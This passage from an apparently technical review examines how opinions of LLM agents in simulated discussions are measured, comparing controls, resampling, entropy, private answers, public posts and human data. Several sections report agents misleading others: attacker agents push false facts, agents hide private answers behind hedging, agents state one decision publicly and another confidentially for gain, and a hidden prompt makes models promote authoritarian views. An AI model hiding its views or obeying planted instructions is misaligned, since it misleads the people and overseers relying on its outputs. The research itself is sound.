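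In the 2023 simulation by Chuang and colleagues, the repeated statements are the agent's own reports. Ten stored reports that all reject a theory may make the next rejection more likely, whatever the latest tweet contains. Hu and Qu did not test this directly, because the lines they inserted contradicted the model's answer. Their models also had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A researcher could test for this effect by running the same simulation twice, once with stored reports and once with side queries.

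### How opinions move without discussion

A no-discussion control shows how far opinions move when agents answer repeatedly without hearing from anyone else. Chuang and colleagues had each of their ten agents give ten reports without seeing any tweets. The opinions tended to move towards the facts, as they did in the groups that talked. In a further control, they also removed the personas and asked the model for ten reports. They conclude that the model has a built-in leaning towards accurate statements. The average B of -1.33 for false claims therefore does not measure the effect of discussion.

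Chuang and colleagues show graphs of the controls on the topic of global warming but give no values of B or D for them. They call the reports independent but don't say whether an agent's earlier reports stayed in its memory. If every report had the same context, the ten answers were draws from one distribution, so they could differ systematically from the assigned opinion but not drift from one report to the next. A gradual drift would mean that stored reports influenced later ones.

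Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report results for six models. In their control, the ten agents answer the six-item questionnaire for 20 rounds without writing or hearing any statements. The personas in the main comparison lean one way or the other without being firmly committed, and their opinions start with a standard deviation of 0.47. The table compares the final spread of opinions with and without discussion. For four of the models, the value without discussion is calculated from the published differences.

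| Model | Final spread, no discussion | Final spread, discussion | Change from 0.47 with discussion | Discussion minus no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | -0.13 | -0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | -0.35 | -0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | -0.26 | -0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | -0.39 | -0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | -0.31 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | -0.11 | +0.09 |

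Agents in all six models ended closer together after discussion than they started, but measuring the effect of discussion requires comparing them with a control in which agents heard nobody. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much in the control, so their convergence is not evidence that they influenced each other. GPT-4.1 agents converged only slightly with discussion but moved apart without it, so discussion had the largest effect on them of the six models. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended further apart with discussion than without it.

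The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each figure comes from only a few runs. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also acknowledge that the control removes two things at once, since agents neither see others' statements nor write their own. The program kept showing agents their own recent opinions, so the control involves re-asking rather than resampling. These stored answers could cause part of the movement seen without discussion, and running a version that deleted every answer would show how much.

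The results are easier to interpret when the personas are strongly committed. The researchers gave five agents firm views in favour of subsidies and five firm views against. They tested five models without discussion, and in all five, every agent was still on its original side after 20 rounds. On a scale from -1 to +1, the agents moved a little, by an average of 0.08 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 0.26 for Claude Opus 5.

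When the committed agents talked, those played by Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.51 points on average, and only 60 percent kept their side. Their final spread was 0.18, compared with 0.41 without discussion, so "convergence through discussion" is a fair description here. Discussion had no such effect on the model's less committed personas, perhaps because they had already converged on their own and had little disagreement left. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents all kept their sides with or without discussion.

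### Separating influence from other changes

A no-discussion control compares whole groups, whereas Hao and colleagues made the comparison for each answer. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of these disputed questions, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from the same initial answer. When agents saw nothing from the others, 37.0 percent of answers changed. This rose to 46.9 percent when they saw the others' answers, and to 50.6 percent when they also saw the others' reasoning.

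Of the answers that changed after an agent saw the others' choices, 55 percent also changed without that information. A study with only the discussion conditions might therefore have wrongly attributed changes in about half the answers to the group. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29.3 percent of the cases in which the agent kept its answer when alone, or 18.5 percent of all cases.

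Even this stricter count may be too high. The published figures imply that 1,094 answers changed only when agents saw the others' choices, while 581 changed only when they didn't. Noise would produce both patterns equally often, so as many as 581 of the 1,094 changes might be due to chance, which would leave about 513, or 10 percent of all 5,200 cases. The true number could be higher if seeing others agree also kept some agents from changing their answers. Repeating the version without peers would show how much of the change is noise.

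The baseline also depends heavily on the model. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers on disputed questions, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. When Qwen3-Plus saw what others had chosen, it changed only 47.8 percent. All these rates come from questions on which identical agents had already disagreed, so they overstate instability on ordinary questions.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven model judges voted, saw one another's verdicts and voted again. Leaving out ties, 96.3 percent of the 270 changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. Noise alone can't explain this, because it would move about as many judges away from the majority as towards it. A shared drift could explain it, even if the judges didn't influence one another. If asking again pushes every judge towards the same verdict, and most already hold it, nearly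 all changes will be towards the majority. Such drift is a realistic possibility, since the agents of Chuang and colleagues moved towards the facts both alone and in groups.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model many times alone and many times after showing it the answers of others, then compares the two distributions instead of relying on single answers. If the model sometimes gave the group's answer when alone, the group may have settled an existing uncertainty. If it never did, a shift toward that answer is closer to the conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch studied in the 1950s.

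The same method would work inside a simulation of opinion change. At step 14, the program could make two copies of Ruth's context, add the tweet about the tracking station to only one, and ask each copy several side queries. The difference between the average answers would estimate the effect of the tweet. A single estimate would be imprecise because Ruth's direct answers have a variance of 1.04. With five answers per copy, its standard error would be 0.64 points. Averaging the estimates from 100 steps would reduce the standard error to about 0.06 if the noise were similar and independent across steps. That is small enough to detect even a weak influence.

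### Entropy as a sign of instability

Resampling takes many calls, but a single call can provide a warning of instability if it returns the answer probabilities. Brockers and colleagues use their entropy, measured in bits:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Ruth's answer probabilities from the earlier examples give 1.98 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five answers. An agent with 95 percent on one answer and 5 percent on another has only 0.29 bits. In the researchers' statistical model, the standard deviation of an agent's next change of opinion increases with entropy:

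σ = ε·H + σ₀

The coefficient ε is the effect of entropy, and σ₀ is a baseline that depends on the topic. Entropy correlated positively with the variance of the next change for all six language models, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. Most of the variation came from the baseline, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a stable opinion. Entropy also doesn't predict which way the opinion will move.

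Asking again is most informative for agents near the middle of the scale. In Llama, Qwen and DolphinMixtral, a neutral average usually came from probabilities spread over several answers, whereas Mixtral, GPT-4o mini and Grok mostly put their probability on the neutral answer. Two groups with the same B could therefore differ in how far their members are likely to move next. For Llama and DolphinMixtral, entropy tended to rise as the discussion went on, so measuring it only at the start would have underestimated later instability.

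Part of the correlation could come from the limits of the scale. An agent with an expected value close to -2 must have almost all its probability on that answer, so its entropy is low and it can move in only one direction. Comparing agents with the same expected value but different entropies would show whether entropy predicts instability beyond this effect.

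## Private answers compared with public messages, behaviour and human records

An agent can give the same rating every time a program asks and still write posts that contradict it. Repeated questioning can't detect this because it only compares the agent's ratings with each other. If the rating from Ruth Keller, the invented librarian, reflects a general opinion about the Moon landings, it should help predict what she tells other agents and which books on the subject she would order for her school. If she stands in for a real librarian, her rating should be close to the one that librarian would give.

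These comparisons need evidence that does not depend on the rating. In the 2023 simulation, where Ruth's reports stay in her memory, a tweet that agrees with her last report may just repeat it. A side query avoids this problem.

### Hidden answers in a group discussion

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang and colleagues simulate conversations among ten agents, up to three of which are attackers that push a false answer. After each of 16 rounds, the researchers question the other agents separately from the conversation. Every agent speaks once per round, in random order, and sees the last five rounds. The ordinary agents receive only a name, a trait such as "historian" or "teacher", and an instruction to talk naturally. The researchers used six language models and 143 questions, and they chose the questions so that models would rarely give the false answer unprompted.

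Without attackers, 0.6 percent of the ordinary agents gave the false answer at the end. One attacker raised this to 44.8 percent and three raised it to 60.5 percent. On average across all rounds with three attackers, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 percent of the turns that followed an attacker's message but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 percent.

In one run, the question is where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but the attackers insist on Orchies. An agent named Grace privately answers "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In the chat during that round, she only wonders why so many people have come across Amsterdam, so anyone who read only the chat would think she was undecided.

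The table shows how public messages differed with the private answer when there were three attackers:

| Public message | Private answer false | Private answer true |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Hedges, ignores the claim or is unrelated | 58.3% | 35.8% |
| Rejects the false claim | 7.4% | 61.9% |

Agents that privately gave the false answer were about 15 times as likely as other agents to endorse the claim publicly. From these figures, an agent that endorsed the claim also held it privately in about nine cases out of ten, so public endorsement is good evidence of a false private answer. A lack of endorsement is little evidence either way, because the private answer was still false about 42 percent of the time.

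Part of the gap may arise because an agent that disagrees with an attacker has something to add, whereas one that agrees would only repeat what others have said. The instructions also encourage agents to compare what others have said and to ask questions, which produces messages without a clear position. And the judge that labelled the messages may have missed implicit support.

The timing of the side query could also create a false gap. An agent might reject the claim early in a round, hear three attackers, and change its answer before the query. Huang and colleagues checked this by comparing the first speaker's message in each round with that agent's answer to the query before the round, so that no other message came between the two. The rates were almost unchanged, at 50.7 percent in private and 19.8 percent in public.

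Private answers were also related to whether other agents later switched to the false answer. Among agents that did not yet give the false answer, the chance of switching to it in a given round was 9 percent when no other ordinary agent privately held it and 66 percent when at least five did. Agents can't see one another's private answers, so either those answers correlate with what agents write, or a persuasive exchange that everyone has read moves several agents at once.

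### A belief or a summary of the chat

The side query tells agents to base their answer on their knowledge "and what was discussed". An agent that replies "Orchies" might only be summarizing the discussion. Huang and colleagues therefore restored the saved contexts for a subset of the questions and asked again in other words. The table gives the share of false answers after the last round with three attackers:

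| What the program asked for | False answers |
|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes is correct | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages made anonymous | 53.9% |
| The answer on which the group mainly converged | 61.5% |

Asking for the agent's own view lowered the rate by only 5.7 points. Of the answers that had been false, 86.4 percent stayed false and 9.1 percent became true. Hiding which messages the agent had written made almost no difference, so a tendency to stay consistent with its own messages can't explain the result.

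Some agents distinguished their own answer from the group's. Among agents that reported a false group conclusion, 13.7 percent gave the true answer as their own. The effect of the wording varied by model. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the rate from 69.8 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 4, but Mistral Small's rate stayed at about 66 percent.

These results make it unlikely that most of the false answers were mere summaries. They don't show that the agents held a lasting belief, because every version of the question came with the same five rounds of discussion, in which three attackers repeated the claim. Removing the discussion wouldn't show this either, because the agent being questioned would then never have heard the claim. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and define a private belief as the answer an agent gives from its current context.

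Two further experiments could show whether the changed answer outlasts the attackers' messages and whether it carries over to related questions. In the first, the attackers would stop sending messages after round 8. By the end of round 13, none of their messages would be left in any agent's context, so a false answer could survive only if other agents had kept repeating it. The second would add a question about the country where van de Cappelle was born. Orchies is in France, so an agent that has really changed its view of his birthplace should answer "France". If it answers "the Netherlands", the discussion has changed little beyond its answer to the original question.

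The study also concerns facts, so the rates may not carry over to opinions.

### Agreement in public and dissent in private

Two other studies from 2026 report the opposite pattern, in which agents go along with a group publicly but disagree privately. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompt gave 16 of them a private belief against the policy, told them that others seemed to support it, and asked them to fit in. Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of these agents conformed in public. When YS removed the remark about others and the request to fit in, the range was still 52 to 92 percent.

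However, YS asked for agents' private views of the policy only before the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether the discussion changed those views. The assigned belief also stayed in the prompt throughout, which would have made a private change less likely. The experiment does show that agents often fail to voice an opinion they have been given.

The two studies also treat unclear messages differently. YS scored messages by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming, while Huang and colleagues did not count hedging or silence as endorsement. If every message that failed to reject the false claim counted as conforming, Huang and colleagues' public rate would be about 66 percent, higher than their private rate of 51.6 percent. Whether the public rate is higher or lower than the private rate therefore depends on how researchers count hedging and silence. The same choice arises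 when researchers score a simulation's posts from -2 to +2 and give an evasive post a 0.

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by requiring agents to make a decision. Two agents discuss, for example, whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. On each turn, an agent chooses one of two options in a confidential reply and again in a public one, and only the public reply enters the conversation. In some runs, the prompt adds a reason why one agent would gain by agreeing with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or an upcoming grant application.

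Over 750 runs with ten models, this agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8 percent of turns without the added reason and 39.9 percent with it. They differed in only 0.5 percent when the added text instead supported the agent's assigned priorities. The promise of confidentiality was the same in all conditions, so it can't have produced the large gap by itself. With the added reason, the rate ranged from about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

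In some confidential replies, agents wrote that they had agreed in public to protect a career or a relationship. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the public and confidential replies as outputs for different audiences, and they reject the idea that the confidential ones show the agent's real opinion. A model trained on many stories about office politics can write a plausible confidential doubt as easily as a plausible public compromise.

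The results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the agents received different material. An agent with an assigned view and a reason to hide it tends to keep that view in private, while an agent with no assigned view tends to adopt a claim that others keep repeating. Most simulations of opinion change combine the two situations, since a persona with a starting opinion stays in the context while messages from others accumulate.

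Public agreement may also lead to private agreement later. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model discussions in which agents sometimes withhold dissent and sometimes adopt an answer that has been stated. If a is the rate at which agents adopt stated answers and γ the net rate at which they correct themselves, a group can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the rate of withholding is below

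c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, when γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, the limit is 0.25. Above that limit, too little dissent reaches the group for correction to succeed.

Huang and colleagues observed something similar in agents that privately held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8 percent privately gave the false answer at the end of the round, compared with 1.8 percent of those that rejected it. The endorsement may have caused the switch, or agents already close to switching may have been more likely to endorse the claim. To find out, researchers would have to insert an endorsement into the messages of randomly chosen agents.

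### Agents next to the people they imitate

None of these experiments shows whether the gap between public and private answers resembles the one in human groups. *DEBATE* offers such a comparison because its participants wrote public posts and also gave private ratings. Chuang and colleagues measured how far each group of four converged, using the change in the standard deviation of its members' opinions. The public figure covers the first to the third post, and the private figure covers the ratings before and after the whole discussion. A more negative number means stronger convergence on the six-point scale:

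| Group members | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | -0.08 | -0.10 |
| Agents played by Llama 3.1 8B | -0.18 | -0.34 |
| The same model after training on human discussions | -0.11 | -0.06 |

The agents' private ratings converged more than three times as much as the people's, and their posts converged about twice as much. The evidence for the difference in posts is weaker, because the standard errors are 0.17 for the people and 0.14 for the agents.

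People's public posts and private ratings converged by almost the same amount, whereas the untrained agents' private ratings converged nearly twice as much as their posts. The private ratings cover a slightly longer part of the discussion, but this was equally true for people, so it probably does not explain the difference. A study that scored only the posts would have missed much of the agents' convergence, just as someone reading only the chat would have missed most of the false answers in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

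In one printed example, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news media began at 1, the lowest score, and was still calling them "very biased" in the third round. The untrained agent playing this participant said it had changed its mind and ended at 6, while the trained agent ended at 1. Untrained agents generally moved away from extreme answers more often than people did, and they responded too strongly to their partners' opinions.

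Matching the average convergence is a modest achievement, however. Suppose that one human group converges by 0.4 and another spreads out by 0.2, while both simulated groups converge by 0.1. The averages are identical, but each simulated group is off by 0.3. Chuang and colleagues therefore also calculated errors group by group and person by person. For an individual, the error in a change of opinion is

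error = |(x₁ − x₀) − (h₁ − h₀)|

Here x₀ and x₁ are the agent's opinions at the start and end, and h₀ and h₁ are the person's. If a person moves from 2 to 3 and the agent from 2 to 5, the error is 2. Training on human discussions also reduced these errors in three small models and on topics not in the training data, but it did not remove them.

The errors were larger when agents continued from their own earlier messages than when the program supplied the real human conversation up to that point. A model that predicts a person's next message well may therefore still become less like that person over a whole simulation.

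Even a perfect copy of a participant would have some error, because people do not always give the same rating twice. To show how large this error might be, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1 point to the human ratings and calculated the resulting errors. Estimating the inconsistency directly would require a human no-discussion control, in which the same people are asked again without a discussion.

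### Questionnaires and replies to users

Ratings are harder to compare with behaviour than with posts, which are also statements of opinion, because almost all of a language model's behaviour is text. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used replies to everyday requests as its measure of behaviour. Eight open models first filled in two standard questionnaires on ten basic values, such as power and benevolence, and two on five personality traits. The researchers then took 104 real requests, each with five possible replies, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. Ratings by 681 people had already linked each reply to the values and traits of the people it appealed to.

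For each model, this gave one ranking of values from a questionnaire and another from the replies. The average rank correlations were:

| Comparison | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires thus agreed with each other much better than with the replies. Song and colleagues suggest that models recognize what a questionnaire item measures and answer accordingly. Models could usually identify the value or trait behind an item, but rarely the one behind a reply. The researchers also rewrote the items to be less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Answers about the same trait then became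 less consistent. This is another reason to be cautious about high alphas, since a model may be consistent only because it recognizes that several statements belong together.

The low correlations may also come from the measure of behaviour. A reply's score is its log-probability, log P(reply | request), and a value's score is the average over all replies linked to it. A value could therefore rank low because its replies are long, which lowers their probability whatever values they express, or because they answer requests whose replies are less predictable. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities per token, and the gap remained. That corrects for length but not for differences in predictability between requests. Correcting for those would require comparing each reply only with the other replies to the same request.

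The cap that unreliability puts on a correlation is lower still when both measures contain error:

√(reliability of the answers × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If the reliability of the answers is 0.74 and that of the behaviour measure is only 0.1, the limit on the correlation between them would be 0.27, close to the observed values. A reliability as low as 0.1 is possible, because replies linked to the same value received scores almost as varied as those of randomly grouped replies. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that the questionnaires failed.

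The experiment with personas is less open to this objection. Song and colleagues told seven models to play personas such as a right-wing person or someone over 80, and recorded how each value's score changed. They compared the changes with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. Because they compared each reply with itself, differences in length and predictability largely cancelled out.

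The comparison uses a cosine, which is 1 when two patterns of change point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they point in opposite directions. It averaged 0.60 across eight personas for the long values questionnaire and -0.03 for the replies. For the right-wing persona, the figures were 0.70 and -0.69. A demographic persona can therefore produce convincing survey answers without making the model's other text resemble the group's.

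This matters most for simulations that describe agents only by age, education or party. Many simulations of opinion change also give each agent an explicit opinion, which the model can follow when it writes a post. This experiment used fixed texts as replies, and a model might express a persona more clearly in its own words.

### Privacy attitudes and choices

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared simulated populations with the results of 15 human studies, using 30 tests that are each scored from 0 to 100. Four tests compare attitudes on questionnaires. Eleven test whether a change in the situation alters a choice, such as whether people disclose more on a casual website than on an official-looking one. The other 15 check relationships, such as whether agents who are more concerned about privacy also see more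 risk.

Over twelve models and four kinds of persona, the average was 65.9 for attitudes, 56.1 for behaviour and 59.2 for relationships. These numbers look directly comparable, but the formulas behind them differ. An attitude score falls with the distance between the simulated and the human mean, and 65.9 corresponds to about 0.68 standard deviations. For behaviour, the score depends on the ratio r between the rates of a choice in two situations. When r is at least 1, it is

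score = 50 + 50 · ln(r) / ln(100)

up to a maximum of 100. If the situation makes no difference, r is 1 and the score is already 50. The median score of 51.5 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.15, so the typical simulation barely reproduced the direction of the human effect. The formula also leaves out the size of that effect, which means that agents who overreact can score higher than agents who react as people do.

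Agents given personas written for the situation had the best behaviour scores, 58.6 on average, but the worst attitude scores, 54.5. General descriptions of a person's approach to privacy raised the attitude score to 71.9. In one test, agents with these general descriptions gave a website false information almost every time, whether or not it displayed a link to its privacy policy. With personas written for the situation, all 100 agents gave false information when there was no link, but only 21 did when there was one.

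Li and colleagues did not test whether an individual agent's attitude predicted its choice. Their study can show that a population of agents has realistic attitudes and unrealistic choices, or the reverse, but not how much can be learned about one agent from its rating. The agents also made their choices in response to descriptions of a situation, so the choices are closer to statements of intent than to acts with consequences.

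### Free answers and political writing

The authoritarianism tests by Einwiller and colleagues allow a direct comparison between ways of asking. The researchers calculated how often each model expressed authoritarian views in 1,000 ordinary writing tasks on political issues, then correlated these rates across 14 models with the rates from three artificial tests:

| Artificial test | Correlation with writing tasks | 95 percent interval |
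|---|---|---|
| Free discussion of questionnaire statements | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Choice of action in an invented situation | 0.56 | -0.05 to 0.86 |
| Fixed ratings of questionnaire statements | 0.01 | -0.47 to 0.61 |

The fixed ratings did not help to predict which models would write authoritarian texts, while the free answers did. This favours designs that score free reports, like the 2023 simulation. But the intervals overlap widely, so 14 models are too few to establish that free answers are better. (Reversing the answer options made little difference to the ratings, so a preference for the last option is an unlikely explanation.)

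Free answers and writing tasks also share a method, since both produce long texts that were judged by language models, including versions of Gemma 4 in each case. If a judge misclassified a certain style as authoritarian, a model that wrote in that style would have a higher rate in both tests, which would raise the correlation between them. Fixed ratings need no judge, so this error would not raise their correlation with the writing tasks.

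Einwiller and colleagues also gave the models a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views, which made the free answers of 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian. It also greatly raised the rates in the writing tasks, except for Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5, the two models whose free answers had not become more authoritarian. Free answers and other text therefore changed together, which is not very surprising because the instruction told the models what to promote in everything they wrote. The demographic personas used by Song and colleagues contained no such instruction.

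A correlation across models is only indirectly relevant to a simulation of opinion change. It shows whether a test can rank Grok and Claude. When one model plays all ten agents, the researcher needs to know whether an agent rated +2 behaves differently from one rated -1, and differences between models can't show that.

### When people's acts don't match their words either

A defender of stated opinions could argue that these comparisons set too strict a standard. Many people who express great concern about privacy still hand over their data for a small convenience, a gap known as the privacy paradox. Surveys of their concern have some value even so, because concern is one influence on behaviour, along with habit, effort and the reward on offer. An agent that always acted in line with its ratings would therefore imitate people poorly.

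Li and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They told agents to weigh costs, benefits and convenience as people do in everyday decisions. The average behaviour score rose by 3.1 points, but the attitude score fell by 1.9. One agent had rated itself 5 out of 5 on being "extremely motivated" to take every step to stay safe online, but with the new instruction it chose 3, because it was balancing security against convenience. The lower rating may describe its likely behaviour better, but human respondents tend to give the more idealistic one.

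That argument holds only if agents depart from their stated opinions in the same ways as people, and the human comparisons offer little evidence that they do. In *DEBATE*, people's posts converged about as much as their private ratings, but this was not true of the untrained agents. Song and colleagues found that people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they would identify with, even among participants whose data had not been used to link replies to values. But identifying with a reply is a weaker test than sending it to someone, because it is still a judgment about a text.

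Human research is more consistent with the results on false answers in group discussions. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a persistent minority changes people's private judgments more than their public statements. Three attackers among ten agents are such a minority, so a gap between the agents' private answers and public messages need not be unrealistic. The size of the gap may be unrealistic, however, and the experiment included no human group for comparison.

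The measure to trust depends on what the simulation is meant to predict. Public messages matter most for a study of how a claim spreads through a network, because other agents respond only to them. A study of how the people being simulated would vote in a secret ballot needs the private answers, and a study of what they would buy or sign needs evidence about choices. A simulation that records only one of these measures can support conclusions about another only after someone has taken both measures in the same agents and in comparable people.
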